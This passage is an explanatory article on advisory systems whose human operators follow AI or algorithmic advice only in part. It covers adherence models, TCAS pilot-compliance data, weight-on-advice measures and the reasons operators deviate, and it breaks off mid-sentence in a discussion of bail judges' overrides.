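# When operators ignore or partly follow AI advice: designing advisory systems for imperfect adherence

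## Advice, human action and the gap between them

An advisory system recommends an action in a running process and leaves it to a person to act. The recommendation may be a cockpit instruction to climb, a speed shown on a dashboard or a new setpoint for a chemical plant. *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy* (Ma, Bastianello and colleagues, 2026) adds the examples of household thermostats and irrigation. The operator is the person who receives the advice and controls the process, such as a pilot, driver, plant controller, doctor or shop manager. The operator may follow the advice, change it or ignore it.

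Operators often ignore AI advice or follow it only in part. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, cite a field experiment at a car-parts retailer in which merchants overrode a data-driven tool's recommendations 71.24% of the time. The overrides cut profitability by 5.77% on average, but raised it for products whose sales were still growing, probably because the tool had little sales history for those products and the merchants knew more. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), an experiment on pension portfolios, rejects both the hypothesis that AI advice has no effect on people's choices and the hypothesis that people follow it in full.

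### The advisory loop

In a control task, advice comes in a repeating cycle:

1. The system observes the state of the process, for instance a car's speed and the gap to the car in front.
2. From that state it computes advice and displays it.
3. The operator acts.
4. The action changes the state, together with whatever else is going on.
5. The system observes the new state and computes the next advice.

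*Cooperative Advisory Residual Policies for Congestion Mitigation* (Hasan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024), a paper on speed advice for drivers, models steps 2 and 3 as two policies in series. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a set of probabilities over actions, to each state. The advisor's policy takes the state and returns an advised speed. The driver's policy takes the state and the advised speed and returns the car's actual speed. It includes the state because the driver is also looking at the road and can respond to the same advice differently in an empty lane than behind a row of brake lights.

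Full automation removes step 3 and sends the computed action straight to the motor or valve. Shared control is harder to tell apart from advice, and people use the term loosely. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) uses a distinction that Sheridan and Verplank drew in 1978. Human and computer share control when they work on the same task at the same time, and trade control when they work on it at different times. A steering wheel that applies a gentle guiding torque while the driver also steers is shared control. Adaptive cruise control, which the driver switches on and then supervises, is traded control. On this account, decision support is not shared control, because the machine only makes a suggestion and the human must then decide and execute.

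*Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* (2026) models the input to the controlled process as the plain sum of the human's and the automation's commands, so the automation's command still reaches the process if the human does nothing. In an advisory system, the machine's advice has no effect if the operator does nothing new, and it can have the opposite of its intended effect if the operator misreads the display. The designer therefore cannot predict the effect of the advice without some model of the operator.

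### Baseline and effective policy: a machine that wears out

The usual model for step-by-step decisions is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has four main parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of moving from each state to each other state under each action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones.

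In this example, a machine is either working or worn, and each week an operator decides whether to wait or repair it. The numbers are invented.

| State | Action | Reward this week | State next week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | Wait | 10 | Working with probability 0.9, worn with probability 0.1 |
| Working | Repair | −5 | Working |
| Worn | Wait | 4 | Worn |
| Worn | Repair | −5 | Working |

Solving an MDP means finding the policy that collects the most reward over time. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet add up expected future rewards, using a discount factor to give later ones less weight, but the long-run average reward per week is easier to work out by hand.

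An operator's baseline policy is what they would do in each situation without advice. Suppose the operator hates stopping the line, so their baseline policy is always to wait. The machine eventually wears out and stays worn, and the plant earns 4 a week from then on. The best policy, which an advisory system would recommend, is to wait while the machine works and repair it as soon as it is worn. The machine then works for ten weeks on average and takes one week to repair, so an average eleven-week cycle brings in 100 − 5 = 95, or about 8.6 a week.

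Now let the operator follow the advice only some of the time. The adherence level, written θ, is the probability, from 0 to 1, that the operator does what the system advises. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet combine it with the two policies to get the effective policy, the one that governs what actually happens:

effective policy = θ × advised policy + (1 − θ) × baseline policy

The formula mixes probabilities. With θ = 0.5, the operator of the worn machine makes a full repair in half of the weeks on average and no repair in the others. The machine now stays worn for two weeks on average, one of waiting (4) and one of repair (−5). Twelve weeks bring in 99, or 8.25 a week.

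So half the adherence yields more than nine tenths of the gain. Ignoring the advice one week loses little here, because a worn machine stays worn and the same advice comes back the following week. In other processes, partial adherence can do much more harm. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that for any adherence level strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP in which the advice that would be best if the operator always followed it does worse than no advice, by an arbitrarily large margin. This happens when the advice leads the process into a state that the operator would normally avoid and handles badly.

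In the machine example, measured adherence also depends on which states are counted. While the machine works, the advice and the baseline policy are both to wait. Only the worn state is a contested case, meaning one in which the advice differs from what the operator would have done anyway. With θ = 0.5, the operator's logged actions would match the advice in eleven weeks out of twelve, although the operator follows only half of the advice to depart from the baseline policy.

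The adherence level θ does not show why an operator does not follow advice. An operator who distrusts the software, one who was looking elsewhere and one who has heard a bearing grind can all have the same θ.

### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

An older vocabulary does bring in a judgment on the operator. Parasuraman and Riley, in a 1997 paper that later work on automation still takes as its starting point, distinguished four things:

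- **Use** is the operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off.
- **Misuse** is overreliance, which leads to failures of monitoring and to biased decisions.
- **Disuse** is neglect or underuse of automation.
- **Abuse** is the designer's or manager's doing: automating a function without due regard for the consequences for human performance, so that the operator's job becomes whatever is left over.

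Abuse can cause the other two failures, misuse and disuse, so a bad response to advice is not always the operator's fault.

Misuse of advice mostly means following a wrong recommendation. De Winter and colleagues describe two forms of misuse among people who use decision aids. In an error of commission, the operator follows the aid's advice although other available indicators show that it is invalid. In an error of omission, the operator fails to act because the aid gave no advice. De Winter and colleagues cite a review of 158 such errors by drivers using satellite navigation, 28% of which involved a death.

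Disuse commonly starts with false alarms, and Parasuraman and Riley trace many of those to designers who ignore the base rate, which is how often the dangerous condition occurs at all. Suppose a fault is present in one of every 1,000 checks, and a detector catches 99% of faults but wrongly flags 1% of healthy cases. In 100,000 checks, the detector flags 99 of the 100 faults and 999 of the 99,900 healthy cases. About ten in eleven alarms are false, even though the detector is right 99% of the time, so an operator who stops reacting immediately to every alarm has correctly learned that most of them are false.

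De Winter and colleagues define disuse as failing to use automation when using it would be appropriate, and misuse as unjustified use. Applying either term requires knowing what the right action was. A log that shows a refusal does not include that information, so an analyst needs to get it from another source before calling the refusal disuse or misuse.

### Compliance and reliance

Some aids only give a signal when something is wrong, and then the operator has two things to respond to: the signal and its absence. Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, separated them. Compliance is acting when the aid gives an alert. Reliance is refraining from action, or from precautions, as long as it gives none. Leaving the building when the smoke detector rings is compliance; going to sleep because it is quiet is reliance. (Control engineers such as Ma and colleagues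 use "compliance" more broadly, for doing what the system advises.)

Schuler and Yang, in *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, divide each response further, by whether the person verifies the alarm. Someone who leaves as soon as a fire alarm rings complies blindly, while someone who checks for smoke before leaving has verified the alarm. The difference matters for an advisory system because a pilot or driver may not have time to verify its advice.

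In theory, false alarms should reduce compliance with alerts, and misses should reduce reliance on the alarm's silence. Experiments only partly support this. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had 32 students do a joystick tracking task while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. One group's alarm caught every failure but gave 32 false alarms in 80 trials. Another group's alarm gave no false alarms but missed 32 of 40 failures. The misses seemed to reduce only reliance, while the false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance. Even while the alarm was silent, the group with false alarms tracked worse than people with a perfect alarm, presumably because they kept checking the gauge.

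That result could have been an accident of the design, because each group had only about eight people and the alarms erred in only one direction. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, tested 60 students with cues that could be wrong both ways. The students searched blurred grids for the digit 3 after seeing a red cue ("threat") or a green one ("no threat"). Whether the green cue was right 75% or 95% of the time made no detectable difference to how they treated the red one. But when the red cue was right only 75% of the time, they stopped using the green cue altogether, although it was right 90% of the time. The asymmetry therefore looks real, at least in laboratory tasks with students. It suggests that if a designer accepts extra false alarms to avoid misses, operators will also rely less on the system when there is no alarm.

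In Schuler and Yang's own experiment, with 41 participants and 100 trials each, average blind compliance rose from 0.29 in the first quarter of the trials to 0.54 in the last, and average blind reliance from 0.44 to 0.65. The compliance average hid large differences between participants. By the end, some 15 of them followed more than 90% of the alarms without checking, and about as many did so for fewer than 10%. Few were near the average, so a system tuned to an operator with θ = 0.54 would have suited hardly any of them.

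### Advice for an operator who always obeys

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet write that most algorithmic recommendations come from an optimisation that assumes perfect implementation. The designer works out which action would be best and displays it as advice, without allowing for the operator doing something else. Hasan and colleagues find this assumption stated outright in earlier work on speed advice, where the driver's action equals the advised action. The assumption is easy to inherit because the traffic-smoothing policies behind that work were meant for autonomous vehicles, for which it is close to true. There are exceptions, notably in aircraft collision avoidance, where designers have long allowed for pilots who follow advice inaccurately.

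Ma and colleagues formulate the problem correctly. In situation x, the system recommends r and the operator takes action a, which results in a loss ℓ(a, x). The system should choose the r that minimises the expected value of ℓ(a, x), where a follows P(a | r, x), the distribution of operators' actions in situation x when the advice is r. The design error is to replace a with r. This removes the distribution from the problem, so the system minimises ℓ(r, x), the loss from an action the operator may not take.

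A single driver who only partly follows advice can slow everyone else. Hasan and colleagues simulate forty cars on a single-lane ring road, where a steady 8.65 m/s (31 km/h) gives the highest average speed. Suppose one driver always stays 2.5 m/s (9 km/h) below the advised speed. This is the smallest nonzero offset in their simulations, and it seems plausible given how people drive near speed limit signs. When the system advises 8.65 m/s, this driver holds 6.15 m/s, and because nobody can overtake, the other thirty-nine cars also average 6.15 m/s in the long run. Each time the system updates its advice, it again computes that 8.65 m/s is best and displays it, so the shortfall persists.

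The adherence level θ does not help describe this driver. Taken literally, θ is 0 because the driver never holds the advised speed, yet any change in the advice changes the car's speed by exactly the same amount. If the system logs the advised speed as the driven speed, it will also learn, incorrectly, that traffic at 8.65 m/s is as slow as traffic at 6.15 m/s.

If a driver travels 2.5 m/s slower than advised, the system would have to display 11.15 m/s to get a speed of 8.65 m/s. But a driver who followed the advice exactly would then go 2.5 m/s too fast, so the system needs to estimate how the driver responds to advice before it can adjust the displayed speed.

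## Measuring what operators do with advice

That estimate has to come from a timestamped log of the advice, the operator's actions and the state of the process. Operators depart from advice in several ways, and each shows up differently in the log.

| Response | Trace in the log |
|---|---|
| Full | The action reaches the advised value in the time allowed and stays there |
| Late | The action reaches the advised value, but well after the advice changes |
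| Weak | The action moves in the advised direction and stops short |
| Offset | A steady gap separates the action from the advice |
| Wavering | The action oscillates around the value the operator is holding, even while the advice stays still |
| Switching | Stretches that track the advice alternate with stretches that ignore it |
| Selective | The operator follows advice in some kinds of situation and not in others |
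| Opposite | After the advice appears, the action moves away from it |
| Switched off | The log contains no advice, or a status flag shows that the aid is off |

Operators can also overshoot. Partial compliance means moving in the advised direction, but too little or too much. An operator can show several responses at once, such as a driver who responds late and also holds an offset. Logs rarely record whether the operator saw the advice, so an analyst usually cannot tell an override, where the operator sees the advice and does something else, from advice that went unnoticed.

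### Offset, gain and delay

When advice and action are both numbers that change over time, such as speeds, one equation covers several of these responses:

y(t) = c + g·a(t − τ) + e(t)

Here y(t) is the operator's action at time t, and a(t − τ) is the advice τ seconds earlier. The gain g is how far the action moves when the advice moves by one unit. The constant c is the offset, and e(t) is the remainder, including wavering. An operator who follows advice exactly has c = 0, g = 1 and a delay τ near zero.

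In this invented series, a dashboard advises a speed in km/h and the system logs the car's speed every five seconds.

| Time (s) | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 35 | 40 | 45 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 60 | 60 | 60 | 70 | 70 | 50 | 50 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Speed | 55 | 54 | 56 | 56 | 54 | 64 | 62 | 46 | 48 | 54 | 56 |

To fit the equation, guess a delay, pair each speed with the advice from that many seconds earlier, and find the straight line with the smallest sum of squared errors. Then try other delays and keep the best. The eight speeds from 15 seconds onwards give:

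| Delay tried (s) | Gain | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.40 | 200 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 239 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 8 |
| 15 | 0.15 | 255 |

A ten-second delay fits far better than the others. The line is y = 7 + 0.8a, and every speed is 1 km/h above or below it. This driver reacts ten seconds late, makes 80% of each advised change and wavers by 1 km/h.

If the model includes no delay, the gain comes out negative. An analyst who compared each speed with the advice displayed at that moment would conclude that the driver tends to do the opposite.

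The constant is also easy to misread. The gap between action and advice is c + (g − 1)a, which equals c only if the gain is 1. Here c is +7, yet the driver is slower than advised, by 3 km/h when the advice is 50 and by 7 km/h when it is 70. The driver in Hasan and colleagues' ring-road simulation had g = 1 and c = −2.5 m/s, so in that case the constant was the gap.

The fit can go wrong in other ways. If the advice never changes, the fit can't separate the offset from the gain. A driver who switches between following the advice exactly and ignoring it can have the same average gain as one who always goes halfway. Refitting the equation over shorter stretches can show whether the gain jumps between 0 and 1. And if the system and the driver both respond to the same brake lights, the gain will be positive even if the driver never looks at the display. To rule that out, the analyst needs some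 driving without advice, or small random changes in the advice that are unrelated to the road.

### Weight on advice

A one-off judgment, such as a sales forecast, leaves no series to fit. Researchers instead ask for a first judgment, show the advice and then ask for a final one. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces this set-up to earlier research on human advice, in which a "judge" hears from an "advisor" and decides what to do. The usual measure is the share of the distance from the first judgment to the advice that the final decision covers:

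weight on advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

Someone who forecasts 100, sees advice of 140 and settles on 115 has put a weight of 15/40, or 0.375, on the advice. This measure becomes unreliable when the advice is very close to the first forecast. If the advice is 101 and the same person ends at 103, the weight is 3; if they end at 98, it is −2. Both revisions are small and may have nothing to do with the advice.

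*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), a forecasting experiment, handles this by excluding rounds in which the gap was below five units and clipping the remaining ratios to between 0 and 1. The average weights were then 0.38 for a company's AI, 0.41 for a personal AI and 0.44 for a human expert. Clipping gives a person who moves away from the advice a score of 0, the same as one who ignores it.

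The alternative in the same experiment is to pool the rounds and fit one weight by least squares, which gives rounds with larger gaps more influence. If one round has a gap of 40 and a move of 15, and another has a gap of 1 and a move of 3, the two ratios average 1.69, while the pooled weight is (40×15 + 1×3)/(40² + 1²) = 0.38. Pooling seems the safer default, although it will understate the weight on nearby advice if people discount distant advice more heavily. Neither method shows whether everyone moves 40% of the way or 40% of people adopt the advice outright, so the analyst should also plot the individual weights.

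### Agreement and adherence in discrete choices

When operators pick from a few options, the obvious measure is how often their choice matches the advice. This raw agreement can be high even when the advice has no effect. In *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), an experiment on AI support for pilots choosing an airport, all but one participant in one scenario chose Casablanca, which the AI favoured. Almost all the pilots working without the AI chose it too. In another scenario, the AI recommended Hanover, and the concern was that pilots would accept this without considering the traffic. One of eight pilots chose Hanover without the AI, compared with six, four and three of eight using three versions of it. With groups this small, only the difference between one and six is hard to attribute to chance, but that difference does suggest the advice had an effect.

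The correction is simple arithmetic. Suppose an operator does the advised thing in 80 of 100 decisions and would have done it unaided in 70. If the operator always carries out the 70 agreed cases, only 10 of the matches come from the 30 contested ones:

adherence in contested cases = (0.80 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 1/3

This is the number to use for the adherence level θ. It is also correct for the machine that wears out, where ten of the eleven matches in twelve weeks were agreed cases, so θ is (11 − 10)/(12 − 10) = 1/2.

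The result depends heavily on the assumption that the operator carries out every agreed case. *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) offers slight support for this, since none of ten students in its pre-study changed a decision that the advice confirmed. But a busy operator may forget a step they agree with. If this operator completes only 95% of the 70 agreed cases, those account for 66.5 of the 80 matches. The other 13.5 matches must come from the 30 contested cases, which raises θ from 33% to 45%.

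*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that a case where the user and the AI agreed from the start cannot show whether the user relied on the advice. Experimenters therefore ask for a decision before they show the advice. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) looks only at cases where the user's first decision differs from the AI's, and counts how often the user switches. Among the studies that *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reviews, eight report raw agreement, and all eight also report either the switching rate or the weight on advice.

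A pilot or driver has no time to enter a first decision, so the analyst has to estimate the baseline policy from a comparison group or from records that predate the aid. This estimate gives the 70% in the formula, but it does not show which individual cases were contested.

### How pilots respond to collision warnings

Researchers have measured on a large scale how pilots respond to collision warnings in daily operation. When the Traffic alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) calculates a risk of collision, it gives the pilot a resolution advisory (RA), an instruction to climb, descend or limit vertical speed. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022), a study for the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, used a year of radar data from busy European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours. Aircraft transponders report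 RAs to the ground, so the study could compare each instruction with the aircraft's later vertical speed.

They examined 1,176 first RAs that lasted at least eight seconds, since a shorter one may not give the pilot time to respond. For 144 of these, the radar message lacked the speed limit, so the percentages below describe the other 1,032. Their first set of criteria, Method A, follows guidance from EUROCONTROL and IATA, the airlines' trade association, and compares the vertical speed eight seconds after the RA with the required one. By this method, pilots followed 38% of RAs, responded too weakly to 24%, flew in the opposite direction in 34% and responded excessively to 4%.

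The 34% figure is mostly a result of the criteria. Suppose an aircraft climbing at 2,000 feet per minute receives an instruction to level off. The standard pilot model allows five seconds to react and then an acceleration of 0.25g, which reduces the climb rate by about 483 feet per minute every second. Eight seconds after the instruction, a pilot who has responded correctly is still climbing at about 550 feet per minute, which Method A can count as an opposite response.

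Method B allows for the reaction time, the acceleration and an error of 300 feet per minute in the radar data. It records an opposite response only if the vertical speed has changed in the wrong direction since the RA. Leaving out three rare RAs to maintain vertical speed, the study's detailed counts allow a comparison on the same 1,029 RAs:

| Response at 8 seconds | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
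| Followed | 388 (38%) | 561 (55%) |
| Too weak | 247 (24%) | 318 (31%) |
| No response | No separate class | 94 (9%) |
| Opposite | 348 (34%) | 10 (1%) |
| Excessive | 46 (4%) | 46 (4%) |

Before Method B existed, *What's Going On Up There?* (Drozdowski and Michalski, 2020) reported that pilots had increased the vertical speed instead of reducing it in about 40% of level-off RAs. Method B finds a change in the wrong direction in one of 759. Pilots' and controllers' associations had already reacted to the earlier figures with dismay, FlightGlobal reported.

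Michalski and Drozdowski leave open which method is better until someone checks the methods against recordings from the aircraft. IATA's *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS)*, a page for airlines, recommends Method B for monitoring pilots' responses, which seems right for judging a pilot. But for predicting how far apart two aircraft will pass, their actual vertical speeds matter, even if a pilot had a good reason for not following the advice.

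Under Method A, compliance is higher for longer RAs. By the 12-second mark, pilots had followed 55% of the RAs that lasted at least that long, and by the 16-second mark, 58%. Michalski and Drozdowski attribute the first rise mainly to the extra time, but the mix of RAs also changes. Climb and descend RAs, which pilots follow least, tend to end sooner, so they make up 26% of the assessed RAs at eight seconds and 11% at sixteen. For climb RAs alone, the share followed falls from 22% to 14%. Method B, which already allows for the delay, gives 55% at eight seconds and 54% at twelve.

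Measuring a pilot's response twice during the same RA helps to separate late responses from weak ones. Of 66 pilots who were responding weakly eight seconds after an instruction to stop descending, 35 were following it fully four seconds later. Of 61 weak responses to climb RAs, only three became full and 33 stayed weak; most of the other RAs had ended.

Climb RAs also show how raw agreement can overstate the effect of advice. An aircraft already climbing at 1,500 feet per minute counts as following the RA even if the pilot changes nothing. Of the 73 aircraft that were climbing when the RA came, 29 counted as following it. Of the 22 in level flight, where the RA clearly called for a change, only 2 counted as following it and 15 showed no response.

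These counts exclude flights with the aid off. In a two-week sample of 122,068 airline flights, 1,715 (1.4%) flew with TCAS out of service, switched off or missing, and 696 (0.6%) reported a mode that gives traffic alerts but no RAs. Some of these cases will be due to technical faults, so a status flag alone does not prove that a pilot rejected the aid.

### What pilots report

Pilots' own accounts suggest far fewer deviations. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA not Followed* (2017) reports a survey answered by 3,800 pilots, of whom 1,321 had received an RA in the previous five years and answered questions about it. Of these, 194 (14.7%) reported at least one RA they could not follow or did not follow precisely. A leaflet with almost the same title, *TCAS RA not followed*, misreports this share of pilots as 15% of RAs. EUROCONTROL estimates that pilots did not follow about 229 of at least 2,048 RAs,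 or 11%.

Applying the pilots' descriptions to that 11% suggests that pilots did not manoeuvre, or manoeuvred in the opposite direction, in about 6% of all RAs, and responded too weakly in about 4%. The radar figures under Method B are 10% and 31%. Pilots report more than half as many outright failures as the radar data show, but only about an eighth as many weak responses, perhaps because a pilot who climbs too slowly believes that they have complied. The survey also differed from the radar data in that it was voluntary and worldwide, relied on memory and included very short RAs.

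Other sources widen the range further. EUROCONTROL cites IATA keyword searches of databases, which found that pilots did not follow 4% of RAs worldwide and 1% in Europe. It also cites 2011 data in which the share was about 35%: pilots flew the wrong vertical speed in 21% of RAs, did not react in 11% and did the opposite in 3%. The 2011 results are much closer to those of Method B than to those of Method A.

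### Drift towards always following

An operator's adherence can also change with experience. In Schuler and Yang's experiment, an aid warned of threats in a simulated drone's pictures. The number of participants who followed more than 90% of its alarms without checking rose from 4 in the first quarter of the trials to about 15 by the end. The number who relied on its silence more than 90% of the time without checking rose from 8 to 20. Silence was correct 84% of the time, and alarms were correct 70% of the time.

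The group at the other extreme, which almost never followed the aid blindly, started at 19 and was about as large by the end. It was already large at the start, and its change in size was small enough to be chance, so the drift was towards always following. Its members did not necessarily ignore the aid, because someone who checks the pictures after every alarm and then acts on the alarm also has a blind compliance of zero.

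These counts probably exaggerate how fixed people's habits were. The aid gave 30 alarms, seven or eight per quarter, so a participant had to follow every alarm in a quarter to reach "more than 90%". Someone who follows each alarm with probability 0.8 has about a one-in-six chance of following eight in a row. A longer window would give a steadier estimate for each operator, but it would also make changes over time harder to see.

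## Finding out why operators deviate and whether they are right

When a log shows that a shop manager orders two days earlier than advised, the right response depends on the reason. The manager may know that Saturday's staff have no time to unpack a delivery, in which case the designer should give the system that information. But if the manager has misremembered last year's sales, the advice was better. The common causes of deviation produce somewhat different patterns in a log, although one operator may deviate for several reasons.

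### Information the system lacks

Advice depends on what the system can observe, and operators often know more. Warehouse workers at Alibaba, for example, pack some orders into smaller boxes than the algorithm recommends, because the algorithm does not account for which items fold.

*Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) reports on a trial at Georgia State University in which five advisors, supported by an early-warning system, held 5,269 meetings with students. Such systems work from administrative records, but the advisors could ask students about money, family and career plans. The study estimates that about two in three of the advisors' interventions plausibly drew on information that an algorithm would not have had.

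The statistical test behind that estimate comes from Alur and colleagues' *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023). Let X be everything the algorithm knows about a case, D the operator's decision and Y the outcome. If the operator knows nothing useful beyond X, then D and Y are independent once X is fixed. So the analyst looks for cases with the same X and checks whether D still helps predict Y among them.

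Suppose a doctor sees ten pairs of patients with matching records. In each pair, the doctor admitted one patient and sent the other home, and only one of the two needed hospital care. If the doctor admitted the right patient in nine pairs, chance is an unlikely explanation, because coin flips would do at least that well only about 1% of the time (11/1,024). Alur and colleagues applied their test to emergency doctors treating gastrointestinal bleeding and found strong evidence that the doctors used information missing from a common risk score.

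A doctor can pass this test and still make poor decisions overall by giving too much weight to a true but minor fact. The test is also harder to interpret when the decision changes the outcome. If advisors offered an effective tutoring scheme to students at random, the tutored students would do better, and D would depend on Y even though the advisors used no skill in choosing students. Schechtman and colleagues prove that observational data alone cannot establish that advisors targeted their help expertly.

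Missing information is the likely cause of overrides when different operators independently override the advice in the same kinds of cases and can name a fact that the system does not receive.

### Different goals

An operator may have the same information as the system but a different goal. Van Donselaar and colleagues (2010), in *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, studied orders for 19,417 combinations of item and store in five supermarkets. Managers consistently moved orders from peak days to quieter ones. The costs that the system minimised did not include the work of handling goods in the store. Product characteristics such as the size of a case relative to average demand helped predict the changes.

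Managers' goals can also be narrower than the company's. In Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca's *Believing in Analytics*, cited by Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, managers' deviations from price recommendations were consistent with their paying more attention to stock and sales than to revenue. In hospitals, doctors have reordered their tasks to group similar ones, which saves the mental effort of switching but may reduce productivity in the long run.

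When operators deviate because their goals differ from the system's, the deviations usually go in one direction and grow with a drawback or benefit that the system leaves out. A driver who wants to save fuel will drive slower than advised on most days, and slower still when fuel is expensive.

Goals can also make people follow advice that they think is wrong. A judge may hesitate to release a defendant whom the software rates as high risk, because the judge will take the blame if the defendant commits a crime. In that case, high adherence doesn't show that the judge trusts the software.

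### Visible errors

Algorithm aversion is a preference for human judgment over an algorithm's, even when the algorithm is more accurate. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey first documented it in 2015, using tasks such as predicting how well business students would do. People who had seen a statistical model make forecasts, including some that were wrong, became less willing to rely on it, even when it had outperformed the human forecasters.

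*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found the opposite preference, with people giving more weight to the same advice when they believed it came from an algorithm instead of a person. An experiment by Sele and Chugunova, summarised in Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop*, found a similar preference among 292 students who were asked to predict other people's maths scores. When the students had to delegate the prediction entirely, they chose an algorithm over an equally accurate human 66% of the time, although they knew both were wrong by 15 to 20 percentiles on average.

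These results conflict less than they appear to. Logg and colleagues mostly compared an algorithm with another person. Participants' preference for the algorithm weakened when the alternative was their own estimate, and professional forecasters gave it less weight than lay people did. Operators are experienced, choose between the advice and their own judgment, and see the system's mistakes as they happen, so their situation is closer to the one in which Dietvorst and colleagues found aversion to algorithms.

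Even so, people do not always rely less on a system after seeing it make errors. In Schuler and Yang's drone experiment, participants' blind compliance rose over time even though three in ten alarms were false.

A drop in adherence across all types of advice soon after a conspicuous mistake suggests a general loss of trust. An operator who has learned something specific from the mistake, such as that the system misjudges wet roads, should become warier of its advice in the rain but keep following it in dry weather.

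### False alarms

Frequent false alarms also reduce adherence, but an operator who ignores alarms may be weighing the costs correctly. Suppose one alarm in eleven is real, as in the earlier example of a detector that is right 99% of the time. If responding to an alarm costs c and missing a fault costs m, ignoring an alarm costs m/11 on average. Responding is therefore worthwhile only if m is more than eleven times c.

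If this is the cause, adherence will vary between types of alarm according to how often each is right. The operator may also start to check the instruments before acting, which the log will show as a late response. Reassuring the operator would not help, since their estimate of the alarm's reliability is accurate.

### Workload

Evidence suggests that operators often follow advice more when they are busy. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) cite research in which complex tasks and time pressure seemed to increase overreliance. Schechtman and colleagues cite a separate finding that people rely more on algorithms when they have to decide quickly. This may be because checking advice and working out an alternative both take time.

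Workload can still delay a response or cause an operator to miss the advice. The analyst should compare busy and quiet periods for the same type of advice. If late and missing responses come mostly in busy periods, and the operator follows nearly all the advice they respond to, workload is a better explanation than distrust.

### Advice that cannot be carried out

Sometimes operators deviate from advice because they are unable to follow it. McLaughlin and Sinchaisri, in *Managing Human Agents with Compliance-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, list conflict with operating constraints among the known barriers to compliance, but there is little evidence on how often it occurs. EUROCONTROL's survey of pilots, for instance, grouped collision warnings that pilots could not follow with those they did not follow precisely.

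A physical limit can show up in a log of continuous advice. Suppose a car is behind a lorry travelling at 70 km/h. The driver matches the advised speed as it rises from 50 to 70, but stays at 70 when the advice rises to 80 and then 90. In the earlier equation, the gain is 1 below the limit and 0 above it. Fitting one straight line to all the data would make it look as if the driver responds only partly at every speed, which is wrong. If several drivers level off at the same speed on the same road, the road or the traffic is probably the cause.

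### The learning trap

De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023), in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, show that operators may never find out whether the system is better than they are if they see the outcome only when they choose to act. In their example, a doctor decides whether to do a biopsy. The biopsy shows whether the machine was right about the patient, but without one, the doctor has no result to compare with the machine's advice.

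A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Of 1,000 patients, 100 have cancer. The doctor correctly judges 80% of the ill patients and 80% of the healthy ones. The machine is right for 90% of each group, and its errors are unrelated to the doctor's. The table shows what the doctor learns from biopsies when the doctor chooses who gets one and when the machine does.

| | Doctor decides | Machine decides |
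|---|---|---|
| Biopsies | 260 | 180 |
| Cancers found | 80 | 90 |
| Doctor's judgment right among these patients | 31% | 80% |
| Machine right among these patients | 90% | 50% |

Whether the doctor or the machine decides which patients get a biopsy, the one deciding looks worse, because biopsies reveal all of its false alarms and none of its correct all-clears. While the doctor decides, the machine looks far better, so the doctor starts to follow it. Then half of the biopsies done on the machine's advice turn out to be unnecessary, and the doctor's own judgment would have been right for 80% of the same patients. The doctor goes back to deciding alone, and the cycle repeats.

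A doctor who compared cancers found per biopsy would do better than this one. The machine's rate is 50% and the doctor's is 31%. But even that comparison leaves out the cancers each missed.

The decision maker in de Véricourt and Gurkan's model is more careful than the doctor in this example. They hold a probability b that the machine is better and update it by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The proofs track the log-odds, log(b/(1 − b)). The decision maker becomes certain if the log-odds rise or fall without limit, but remains in doubt if they keep returning to moderate values. In Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's summary of the result, in some situations even a rational decision maker never learns the machine's true performance and never stops occasionally overruling it.

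Operators can therefore keep switching between following and ignoring advice even if they have no dislike of algorithms, as ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans, but how do we know* points out in an account of the research. The analyst should suspect a learning trap if the switching shows no trend over time and the records contain outcomes for only one of the two actions. More experience of the same kind will not help the operator, who needs some outcomes from cases in which they would normally not act.

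### Why overridden cases cannot be compared with accepted ones

It is similarly hard to tell whether overrides help. Operators choose which advice to override and which to accept, so the two groups of cases differ from the start. Because of this selection problem, comparing their outcomes doesn't show whether the overrides helped. If doctors override a treatment recommendation mainly for their sickest patients, those patients will die at a higher rate than the others even if every override was right.

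*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city, who decided whether to release defendants before trial in 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm predicted the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest, and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

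Defendants whom judges released against the algorithm's advice had a misconduct rate 14.8 percentage points higher than those released in line with it. This gap is weak evidence about the judges' decisions, because the algorithm had already rated the first group as riskier. The analyst needs to know what would have happened if judges had followed the algorithm, but some of the people it would have released were in jail, where they could not miss court or commit a new offence outside.

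Angelova and colleagues get round this in three steps:

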